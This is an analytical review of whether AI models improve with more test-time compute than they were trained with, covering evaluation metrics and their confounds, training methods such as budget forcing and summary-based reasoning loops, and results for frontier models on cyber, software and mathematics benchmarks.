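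A more efficient model can look as though it extrapolates if an evaluator tests only one large budget. Suppose an old model levels off at 65% after two million tokens, and a more efficient one levels off at 65% after one million. At one million tokens the new model scores higher, but it has gained nothing at larger budgets. Its training tasks would probably need fewer tokens too, so N would fall along with the budget at which it levels off, and the ceiling would hardly change. A model with better extrapolation might match the old one up to N and then climb to 75%.

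Efficiency does not explain most of the recent improvement in the models McFadyen and colleagues tested. They counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two of its runs solved it, then measured how many tokens the successful runs used. Newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. They could solve more tasks on all six, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks.

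*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar pattern over time. Scores rise and the largest useful token budget grows, but the gain per token has no consistent trend. This suggests that the useful range of compute is widening. Better extrapolation would widen it, but so would training on longer tasks, which raises N.

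### How the evaluator records the score

METR's July 2026 note on measuring AI ability classifies the many ways to turn a capability curve into a single number. Five of them use only the agent's own curve.

| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | The score at one chosen budget | Gains at larger budgets |
| Score at practical plateau | The score where further gains become small | The cost of getting there |
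| Expenditure at fixed score | The smallest budget that reaches a target score | Anything the agent can do beyond the target |
| Returns to expenditure | How fast the score rises with more spending | How high the score is to begin with |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | The score after subtracting the cost, at a chosen exchange rate | The shape of the curve away from the best budget |

Another five measures compare the agent with people. The usual time horizon is based on whether the agent matches a human reference score on tasks of different lengths. A continuous version estimates how long a person would need to match the agent's score. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. The other two are the most money an agent could save and the ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score. None of the ten measures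 uses training compute, so without a value for N they cannot show whether a gain is compute extrapolation.

The score may also be wrong. METR (2026) tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds and could each spend up to $10,000 on model use and experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made progress as measured by the best time each had recorded so far, but when METR reran their final programs, they were no faster than the starting point.

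Random variation in timings can make a score rise with compute even when the programs get no faster. Suppose every program an agent tries is equally fast, and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The best of ten timings will on average beat the true time by 1.5 standard deviations, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. An agent that changed settings at random would therefore produce a curve that rises steadily on a logarithmic axis. METR removed this effect by running each apparent improvement more than 40 times. Speedups of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8 remained, and the newer models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars.

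Taking every point on a curve from one long run can also exaggerate a gain, because agents may plan around their budgets. For example, an agent that has a week might spend the first day building tools, scoring 10 after that day and 60 at the end. If told it had only a day, the same agent might start on the task at once and score 40. The gain from six more days would then be 50 points if measured within the single run, but 20 if measured between separate runs. METR therefore recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how they will be scored.

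This problem could affect McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of long and short runs. They reanalysed the long runs as if each had stopped early, rather than making new runs with smaller budgets. If a model paced its work for ten million tokens, its score after the first million may be lower than if it had been given a budget of one million from the start. The comparison would then favour the single long run.

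### Observations that would tell them apart

The most informative experiment would keep the model and tasks fixed and make separate runs with budgets of N, 10N and 100N. The evaluator would tell the agent its budget, accept one final answer per run and give no outside help in choosing it. Testing each rival explanation would then require a further comparison.

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Sign of compute extrapolation |
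|---|---|---|
| Training tasks became longer | Plot the old and new models against multiples of their own N | The new model levels off at a higher multiple |
| Repeated sampling | Compare one run at 10N with ten runs at N, using a realistic way to choose among the ten answers | The single run scores higher |
| Greater efficiency | Compare the old and new models below N as well as above it | The new model's lead grows beyond N and does not vanish at the old plateau |
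| Measurement | Score the final answers again with fresh tests | The gain from N to 10N remains |

A negative result in the second row would be inconclusive, because a model may improve steadily up to 10N and still lose to ten fresh attempts, especially on questions where starting over helps more than thinking longer. The slope and ceiling would then reflect real extrapolation, but a buyer would do better to spend the money on repeated sampling.

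The tests also take a lot of compute. If N is a million tokens, comparing one run at 10N with ten runs at N on 100 tasks takes two billion tokens. Comparing one run at 100N with 100 runs at N on the same tasks takes 20 billion.

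## How models learn to use more compute than they were trained with

Academic teams usually publish the token cap they trained with, so their models can be tested beyond it. In a June 2025 study, Setlur and colleagues ran ten open reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on the AIME 2025 problems with up to about 32,000 tokens, roughly 1.5 to 2 times the models' training budgets. They collected 16 responses to each problem, cut them off at various lengths and counted how many had reached the right answer by then. Scores generally rose until 16,000 tokens, but almost no further between 16,000 and 32,000.

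Tillman believes the same was true of o1 and R1. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it included neither model. Three of the ten models tested were smaller ones that had learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs, and they levelled off too. Models trained with reinforcement learning did not extrapolate much better than the smallest of these three, so RLVR alone was evidently not enough at the time. Context windows were not the obstacle, since such models can usually process texts two to four times as long as their reasoning budgets.

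Wu and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail when given more tokens than its training budget. It may finish its answer within that budget and leave the extra tokens unused. Or it may keep writing past the length of the longest text in its reasoning training, where its output tends to become wordy and repetitive.

### How a token cap becomes a habit

Training can teach a model to stop reasoning early in a few hundred steps. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) further trained three small models that already reasoned at length, using caps of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. After training with a cap of 4,000, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 percentage points higher on AIME than the starting model when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. At the 64,000-token limit, the starting model used about 27,300 tokens per answer and the trained model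 used about 5,000. All 18 main training runs, across the three models, ended with the same reversal.

The researchers also varied the training problems while keeping the cap at 8,000 tokens. The table shows the same model's AIME accuracy before training, after training on competition mathematics, and after training on much easier school problems.

| Token limit in the test | Starting model | Trained on competition problems | Trained on school problems |
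|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 2.8% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 20.7% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |

There were only 60 test problems, so most of these scores are uncertain by about ten points either way, but the middle column shows a clear pattern. The model gained almost 25 points per doubling between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, 6.1 points in the next doubling and nothing after that. If N is the 8,000-token cap, Tillman's two measures are therefore a slope of about 0.25 at 2N and a ceiling no higher than 2.

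Zavidnyi and colleagues trace the habit to the way training scores unfinished attempts. An attempt that reaches the token cap has no answer and gets no reward, so the update makes its text less probable. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the starting model left 95% of its AIME answers unfinished. On problems that hard, most of the penalties fall on long reasoning. On school problems, few attempts reach the cap, and the model kept most of its ability to use a large budget.

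Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers made the model give an answer at the end of each unfinished training attempt, the habit largely disappeared, but so did most of the improvement at 8,000 tokens. They also trained models only to imitate examples of reasoning, without any rewards, and the models picked up the habit when the examples had been cut short but not when they were naturally short.

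An estimate of N has to include every training stage in which the model practised long reasoning. The model in the table's last column could mislead an evaluator, because its latest training had a cap of 8,000 tokens and it kept improving up to 64,000, which suggests a ceiling of at least 8. The starting model did even better at 64,000, so the skill came from earlier training, whose token caps may have been much higher. The experiment shows that training can destroy the ability to use a large budget, but without knowing the earlier caps, we can't tell whether the starting model was extrapolating.

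On some tasks, shorter answers may justify losing that ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model trained with the 8,000-token cap came within 2.2 points of the starting model at the largest budget, with answers less than half as long.

### Making a model continue

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed budget forcing in *s1* (2025) as a way to keep a model reasoning when it would otherwise stop too soon. When the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, software deletes the marker, adds the word "Wait" and lets the model continue. The method can also shorten reasoning by inserting the end marker at a chosen limit and asking for an answer.

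Zavidnyi and colleagues cut the starting model off at 4,000 tokens and asked it for an answer. This raised its score on GPQA-Diamond by 56.2 points compared with letting it run out of tokens, because the model had often done enough reasoning to answer but had not yet given an answer.

Lengthening worked far less well. The researchers added "Wait" up to four times to the answers of the model trained with a 4,000-token cap, under a limit of 64,000. Accuracy didn't change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. These gains are small, but the method also added fewer than 3,000 tokens per answer, because the model stopped again soon after each "Wait". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what 60,000 extra tokens would do. Telling the model its budget in the prompt was no more reliable, because models that weren't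 trained on such instructions mostly didn't follow them.

Setlur and colleagues trained a model to extrapolate and compared it with budget forcing, which added "Wait" two to eight times. Their model gained considerably more from a larger token budget, without being prompted to continue. This suggests that a model must first learn something useful to do with the extra tokens.

### Searching within one chain of thought

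Setlur and colleagues argue that models should learn a search procedure, which they call in-context exploration. The model proposes an answer, checks it, and then revises it or tries something else, all within one chain of thought.

Suppose each of a model's guesses is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the model always recognises a right answer. Then the model fails after k guesses with probability p^k. It can improve by making better guesses, which lowers p, or by making more of them, which raises k. Better guesses help at any budget, but only a model that keeps making new guesses can benefit from a larger budget than it had in training.

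This is the formula for repeated sampling, applied within the chain of thought. The model has to check its own attempts, so the method failed on long multiplication until the model learned to do so. But each attempt can use the ones before it. On the number game Countdown, training made the model less likely to repeat its previous attempt, so its attempts were better than independent guesses.

A model learns to make more tries largely from its wrong answers. A wrong attempt has a negative advantage, and its part of the update is called the negative gradient. This lowers the probability of every token in the attempt, including the token that ended it. Probabilities must add up to one, so other continuations, such as writing "Wait" and checking again, become more likely. If the longer attempts then reach the right answer more often, the rewards reinforce them.

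To test this, the researchers removed the negative gradient and trained only on successes. On Countdown, the number of tries and response length stopped growing, and scores fell. On mathematics problems, more responses ended in a loop of repeated text.

Penalizing failed attempts can make reasoning longer or shorter, depending on how the attempts fail. If a model gives a wrong answer well within the cap, the penalty discourages stopping. But if it runs out of tokens, the penalty discourages the long reasoning that used them up, which is why penalties made reasoning shorter in *Budget Internalization*. Setlur and colleagues also saw this effect when they trained a model with a cap of 4,000 tokens. The model did best at 4,000 but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000.

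A very high cap caused a different problem because long attempts give a noisier training signal. A model trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens and tested at 16,000 scored higher than one trained and tested at 16,000.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. With training capped at 8,000 tokens, using only easy problems gave the best AIME 2025 results at 32,000 tokens, even though AIME resembles the hard problems. Training on all difficulties did better only when the test set had the same mix of difficulties and the test budget matched the training budget, scoring 58.9% against 54.3%. Training on hard problems under a short cap mostly taught the model to stop searching and commit to an answer.

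The researchers therefore raised the problem difficulty and the token cap together, which they call a coupled curriculum. At each stage, they looked for the smallest reasonable cap at which doubling the tokens would raise the current model's score by no more than a fifth. For example, a cap of 8,000 tokens is high enough for a model that scores 40% with 8,000 tokens and no more than 48% with 16,000. Most attempts can then finish, but longer ones still have some advantage for training to reinforce. This led to a first stage on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 and a second on medium and hard problems with a cap of 16,000.

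They applied the recipe to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025. After the first stage of training, the gains continued to about 24,000 tokens, three times the cap at that point, before they began to fade. The final model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its highest training cap. Setlur and colleagues say the main obstacle to going further was that the model repeated earlier parts of its reasoning.

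A developer who tests a model only on problems like those in training could easily miss the benefit of training it with a higher token cap. *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning on mathematics, found that accuracy on such problems stopped improving once the training cap reached 256 tokens, while accuracy on a different kind of problem kept rising up to the highest cap tested, 4,096. The pattern was the same when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test, so the benefit came from the higher training cap and not from extra tokens at test time.

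### Continuing from a summary

Even if a model searches well, a single chain of thought eventually grows longer than any it trained on. Reasoning Cache, a method from Wu and colleagues, prevents this by having the model continue from summaries. The model reasons in rounds of up to 16,000 tokens. After each round, software discards the reasoning and keeps a summary of the model's approach and conclusions, so the next round starts with only the problem and the latest summary. Each summary is usually one or two paragraphs and never more than 2,048 tokens.

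Twelve rounds use up to 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never handles much more than 18,000 at once, so each round is about as long as the ones in training. The software decides how many rounds to run, so the model can't end the whole process early. This is a simple form of context compaction, which evaluators also use when they give frontier models very large budgets.

After thirty rounds, a summary could still look quite different from any the model saw in training. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by storing summaries during training and starting later rounds from them, so the model practised on summaries of increasingly long work. On AIME 2025, a second training stage with stored summaries added 2.7 points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 points at 192,000. Without stored summaries, the same stage added about four points at 192,000.

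The method depends on models being better at continuing from a summary than at solving a problem from scratch. The researchers found that the model most often used its summaries to verify earlier results, and next most often to try a different strategy. Results got worse when the full reasoning was passed on instead of a summary, and also when the summary contained only the answer. Rounds of 8,000 tokens worked as well as rounds of 16,000, but rounds of 4,000 worked less well because nearly half of them ended before the model had made enough progress to summarise.

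Training needs only short attempts. For each problem, the four-billion-parameter model ran three rounds, and the researchers then picked two of the summaries. The model wrote eight attempts from each summary, and each attempt earned a reward only if its answer was right. By Wu and colleagues' formulas, the part of the compute that grows with the square of length is 19 units per problem, where one unit is a single 16,000-token round. Ordinary training on eight chains of 192,000 tokens would use 8 × 12², or 1,152 units, about 60 times as much.

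The next table compares the result with those of other four-billion-parameter models. IMO-AnswerBench consists of olympiad mathematics problems, and FrontierScience consists of physics, chemistry and biology problems. Methods with summaries had 192,000 tokens on the first two benchmarks and 256,000 on the others.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
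| Starting model, one chain of 16,000 tokens | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| After standard training, one chain of 32,000 | 54.8% | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one chain of 81,000 | 81.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |
| Starting model with summaries | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| After standard training, with summaries | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| After Reasoning Cache training, with summaries | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |

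The trained model beat Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialised reasoning model of the same size, on three of the four tests, all except AIME 2025. That exception may matter less than it seems, because it is the oldest of the four tests and the most likely to have leaked into training data.

Much of the gain came from the summary loop itself. On HMMT, the loop alone added 17 points, and training added another 9.6. On FrontierScience, a model with standard training did almost as well as one trained with summaries once it used them too, so practice with summaries contributed very little there. On AIME, the gap between the two kinds of training was 8.9 points, the largest of the four.

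Wu and colleagues did not find a point where improvement stopped, but gains on HMMT slowed. The score rose by roughly seven points per doubling up to 192,000 tokens, and by fewer than three per doubling from there to 512,000. HMMT has 30 problems, so the gain after 192,000 tokens amounts to about one problem.

Repeated sampling does not explain these results. On IMO-AnswerBench, one chain of 256,000 tokens clearly beat a majority vote among 16 chains of 16,000 tokens, which use the same total number of tokens. The researchers also collected hard problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 separate attempts. With 16 chains of up to 256,000 tokens each, the trained model solved nearly 35% of them at least once, compared with 20% for the starting model using the same loop.

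The method has weaknesses. Some problems require a model to go through a long list of possibilities and remember which ones it has tried, and a short summary cannot hold the list. The reward also depends only on the answer at the end of each round, so a model that spent its first round gathering facts for later would earn nothing for it. When Wu and colleagues tried to train the model directly to write summaries, performance suffered, probably because even a good summary earned no reward if the problem was too hard to finish in the next round. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained less from the loop than the starting model did, since it sometimes ignored its summaries or left important details out of them.

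### Running more loops

Looped transformers allow a cleaner test, since researchers can change the number of loops after training. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, warns that better results with more loops do not prove extrapolation, because some models train with a varying number of loops. The gains show extrapolation only if the model runs more loops than the highest number used in training. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that an early large model's performance levelled off beyond the number of loops it had trained with, so it did not meet this standard.

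Developers can instead train models with more loops. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that this generally let models learn problems with more steps, although the extra loops did not always help. However, training with more loops raises N and doesn't show whether the model can improve with more than N loops.

Extra loops can also make a model's answers worse. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a small network that trained with three loops on paths of four connected points. It solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more. A reported limit of twice the training amount would not show this decline, and a user who picked ten loops to be safe would get a wrong answer.

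Researchers call this overthinking. One remedy is to design the network so that its internal state settles and further loops change nothing. That protects an answer the network has found, but it doesn't suit a task in which every loop has to move the computation forward. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Adding a stabilising technique from the settling designs let a different network extrapolate to a depth of 60 in every training run, provided it had trained on rollouts.

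Reasoning Cache uses text to solve much the same problem as looped networks, which is how a model can keep making progress while its input at each step stays close to the inputs it was trained on. So far, though, the looped networks that extrapolate well have done so on small artificial tasks.

### Adding more agents

Agents need to communicate more reliably in larger groups. In Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task, a group of sixteen would need an error rate of about 2% per number to do as well as a group of four with an error rate of 10%. Training in groups of four puts little pressure on agents to become that reliable.

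Wu and colleagues tested their model in two existing systems that approximate a group by pooling solutions. In Recursive Self-Aggregation, the model writes eight solutions, then repeatedly combines random selections of them into better ones. In the other system, adapted from DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs, the model checks its solutions and revises those with the highest scores.

| Model on HMMT 2025 | Recursive Self-Aggregation | Checking and revising |
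|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.3% | 57.5% |
| After standard training | 64.8% | 61.3% |
| After Reasoning Cache training | 70.2% | 65.8% |
| The same, also using summaries within each solution | 75.4% | 74.6% |

Although the model was trained only to continue from its own summaries, it also became better at working from a pool of solutions. Standard training helped in one system and slightly hurt in the other. This suggests that learning to use notes well could help a model work in a group of agents, where most of what each agent reads was written by others.

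The best result used eight solutions, ten cycles of combining them and eight rounds of reasoning each time, or about 640 rounds in total. At 16,000 tokens per round, that is as many as ten million tokens per problem, around 50 times what a single chain was given when it scored 66.3%. Both systems started from eight solutions and followed a fixed, human-designed procedure, so the scores do not show what happens as a trained group grows.

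### Will ceilings and slopes rise?

Tillman expects better context management and multi-agent methods, among other advances, to raise both the ceiling and the slope. The evidence suggests that context management may raise the ceiling. Wu and colleagues report that earlier single-chain methods levelled off at three to four times the training budget. Reasoning Cache was still improving at eight times the longest chain in its first stage of training, or at 32 times if N covers only a single round. These were all small models working mainly on mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to check, and search-heavy problems may benefit much less.

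Better context management may not raise the ceiling, because the ceiling is a multiple of N. Suppose a model has an N of one million tokens and keeps improving up to eight million. Its developer then uses compaction to train a successor on chains of ten million tokens, and the successor improves up to 40 million. The useful budget has grown fivefold, but the ceiling has fallen from 8 to 4 times N. If compaction takes little enough compute to use in training, developers may well prefer training on longer chains to relying on extrapolation.

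There is less evidence about the slope. The best evidence is that training with stored summaries helped more than three times as much at 192,000 tokens as at 16,000, so practice with later rounds seems to make large budgets more productive. But the gains on HMMT still slowed as the budget grew, and nobody has fitted the trend below N, which is needed to estimate the slope properly.

The forecast for groups of agents is the most speculative. Pooling solutions works, and a model can get better at it, but raising the limit on performance would require groups to keep improving as they grow beyond the size used in training. Researchers could check this by training groups of four, then running eight, sixteen and thirty-two agents with the same token limit for each. If communication errors grow as they do in the number-sharing task, the larger groups could do worse than the smaller ones.

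## What large budgets show in frontier models

Evaluators have given leading commercial models 50 million or more tokens per task, about a hundred times what Wu and colleagues allowed for their longest chains. Many of these models kept improving over the whole range. But their developers keep N secret, so the improvement could come either from extrapolation or from training on tasks of that size.

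### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a joint study with Irregular, an AI security company. The two organisations tested models released before and during November 2025 on private hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of model output and tool results. Both used context compaction so that the models could continue past their context windows.

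Success rates rose with the token budget for all the models, but the newer ones gained more. Overall, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Until then, extra budget had rarely made much difference. According to AISI, models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so their scores soon levelled off. Tillman says developers "only started to master" compute extrapolation in the twelve months before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. That fits AISI's timing, but so would a shift to training on much longer tasks in late 2025.

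All the models had the same kind of supporting software, so the differences between them probably come from the models themselves. The 8% figure is based on few tasks. AISI's suite contained 71 of these exercises when McFadyen and colleagues later analysed it, and 8% of 71 is about six. All ten models in their analysis, released between April 2025 and April 2026, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

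An agent rereads its record before every step, and evaluators usually count those tokens each time. An agent that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step reaches 50 million tokens after about 820 steps, but has written only about 820,000 of them. AISI's costs suggest that its runs also consisted mostly of rereading. The runs averaged about $10 and never reached $60, so a run that used the whole 50-million-token budget would have cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. Developers charge several times that for the text their best models write, but they give large discounts on text that a model has already read, because the software can store most of the computation.

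*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study that gives agents 100 million tokens per task, also counts stored input. According to the paper, leaving that input out over a long run would shift a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. But a multiple of N can be distorted if the training and test budgets are counted differently. If the agent in the example had trained on at most 100,000 written tokens, its 50-million-token run would look like 500N, but it would be about 8N if only written tokens were counted.

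### Task length and time horizons

In July 2026, AISI published a broader study that draws on the same cyber data and on McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, so the three reports do not independently confirm one another. Its main new evidence is a plot of the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task against the time a skilled person would take, covering 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks.

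The points roughly follow a power law, in which a task that takes a person T hours needs about c × T^a tokens, where c is a constant and a is between 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but those figures rise much faster than the power law would give. Even with a = 1, if a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task would take 300,000 and a 40-hour week's task would take 12 million.

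The fit may also understate the growth, because the plot can include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, which leaves out the long tasks that needed the most tokens. AISI adds that results vary a lot around the trend and that it has tested only these two fields.

A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers measured time horizons. AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. At the current frontier, this horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

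These increases are smaller than the power law alone would allow. If the models failed only because they ran out of tokens, 20 times the budget should let them complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, so the models also failed long tasks for other reasons. The gains could come entirely from finishing longer tasks, which counts as compute extrapolation only if the models keep working past N.

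The token cap also affects how fast successive models seem to improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, it had estimated eight months. For models released in the year before the July study, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Forecasts based on small budgets could therefore underestimate how fast models will improve.

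A token cap alone could produce this difference. Suppose every task needs 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. With 2.5 million tokens, no model can finish a task longer than two hours. Successive models that could handle tasks of one, two, four and eight hours with enough tokens would appear to stop improving at two. With 50 million tokens, the limit would be 40 hours and the full trend would be visible. The steeper trend would appear even if all the tasks were smaller than N.

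AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Software, mathematics and medicine

McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. All six models had the same supporting software and budgets. In half of the attempts, the models were told after each submission whether it was right or, on HealthBench, what it scored. In the other half, they were told only that the answer had been saved.

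The next table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the top of the range that published evaluations typically use to this study's cap, with both halves combined. TerminalBench tasks are done at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are changes to real software projects.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
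| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Three |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

AISI states that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. This figure and the smaller software gains in the table can both be right, because most of the 25% gain falls within the range that published evaluations already cover. The table also compares token increases of very different sizes. TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, which is only about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the rate was about nine points per tenfold increase. SWE-Bench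 Pro scores rose only about one point per tenfold increase, so that curve was close to flat.

McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of the runs that never found a right answer. The plateaus on these benchmarks therefore show where the models stopped trying anything different, which may be well short of what they could do if pushed to continue. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget, and the benchmark's curves were still rising at the cap.

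Letting the models resubmit answers improved scores on every benchmark. The average gain from first submission to best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and was between 10 and 15 on the other three benchmarks. Resubmission helped on HealthBench even though scores there barely rose beyond 16,000 tokens, because a few revised answers use few tokens. Compaction was on in every run, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

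Comparing one long run with ten shorter ones gives a rough idea of how much uninterrupted work each benchmark needs. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. It took at least five million tokens on TerminalBench, nine million on FrontierMath and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An attempt on those three needed at least half a million to two million tokens before starting afresh became worthwhile. Ten runs also had a smaller advantage with newer models on all five benchmarks, which suggests that newer models were getting better at using a long run.

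The models could use at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time the software called them, which limits what the study can show about chains of thought. DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero on chains of up to 65,536 tokens in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably trained their 2026 models on some chains longer than 16,000 tokens. For a single chain of thought, then, these runs were probably all below N. If so, any extrapolation must have come from taking more steps, revising more answers or continuing from more summaries.

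### Tasks that take a person days or weeks

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps and a single final objective. AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. Linus Folkerts and colleagues published results on it in 2026, and McFadyen and colleagues reused data from five models that had budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five were still making progress when they reached that limit. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off because it could not get past the earlier steps, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the 32 steps.

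No model AISI tested finished the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder describes a chart in which the curves for older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while those for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens. Both of these newer models completed all 32 steps in their best attempts.

The Last Ones is a single exercise, so its curve cannot come from mixing short tasks with long ones. But its chain of 32 steps has a similar effect, because an agent with more tokens can complete more of them. The curve shows that newer models can work through a long sequence without losing track of the task, but it doesn't show whether they were trained on sequences of that length.

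The longest runs come from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original's source code. It can run the original, read its documentation and test its own version on some of the test cases. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, and a solution counts only if its output matches the original's on every test. The agent therefore gets frequent, reliable feedback, the condition under which Tillman expects the highest ceilings.

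Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, and the failed test covered a rarely used command. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so the model cost at most about 3% as much. In Redwood's terms, this is an example of doing a larger task rather than of inference scaling.

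Another attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Most attempts in the original MirrorCode experiments had a budget of one billion tokens, and those on the current leaderboard have a budget of ten billion and a limit of seven days. Most of these tokens must again be text that the agent rereads, because even at 100 tokens a second, an agent writing nonstop for 14 hours would produce only about five million.

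Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June 2026 with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Leading models from a year earlier would have solved only about 30%, according to The Decoder's summary of Epoch AI's account. This progress did not always cost more, since GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, but Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

MirrorCode's programs are open source, and the models have probably seen many of them in training, which weakens it as evidence of long, independent work. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but it may have made some long tasks easier than they look.

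### One mathematical problem at several budgets

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give n pairs multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so no arrangement could do much better than the grid. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

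OpenAI used a general reasoning model, without training it specifically for mathematics or building special software to search for proofs. After checking the proof, the company measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published a chart of the success rates.

A curve for one fixed problem avoids some of the difficulties with benchmark averages, because every point concerns the same task. But OpenAI drew this curve after a model had solved the problem. The company had tried a collection of Erdős problems, and those that remained unsolved at every level of compute tried would have given flat curves at zero. The result shows that extra compute can be very valuable on some problems, but not how common such problems are.

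Solving an open problem does not by itself show that a model used more compute than it did in training. The answer was new, but the model may have spent just as much compute on training problems with known answers. In that case, solving this one would be impressive generalisation but not compute extrapolation. OpenAI gives no training lengths to compare with the curve.

### Models from the second half of 2026

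Newer results mostly indicate that leading models can use larger budgets, though many compare only one or two. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's benchmark charts, describes a curve for GPT-5.5 that starts to flatten shortly after 100,000 output tokens. The curve for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still rising at the end of the tested range. The chart counts only output tokens, so rereading does not inflate the count. The difference between the models could still come from longer training tasks.

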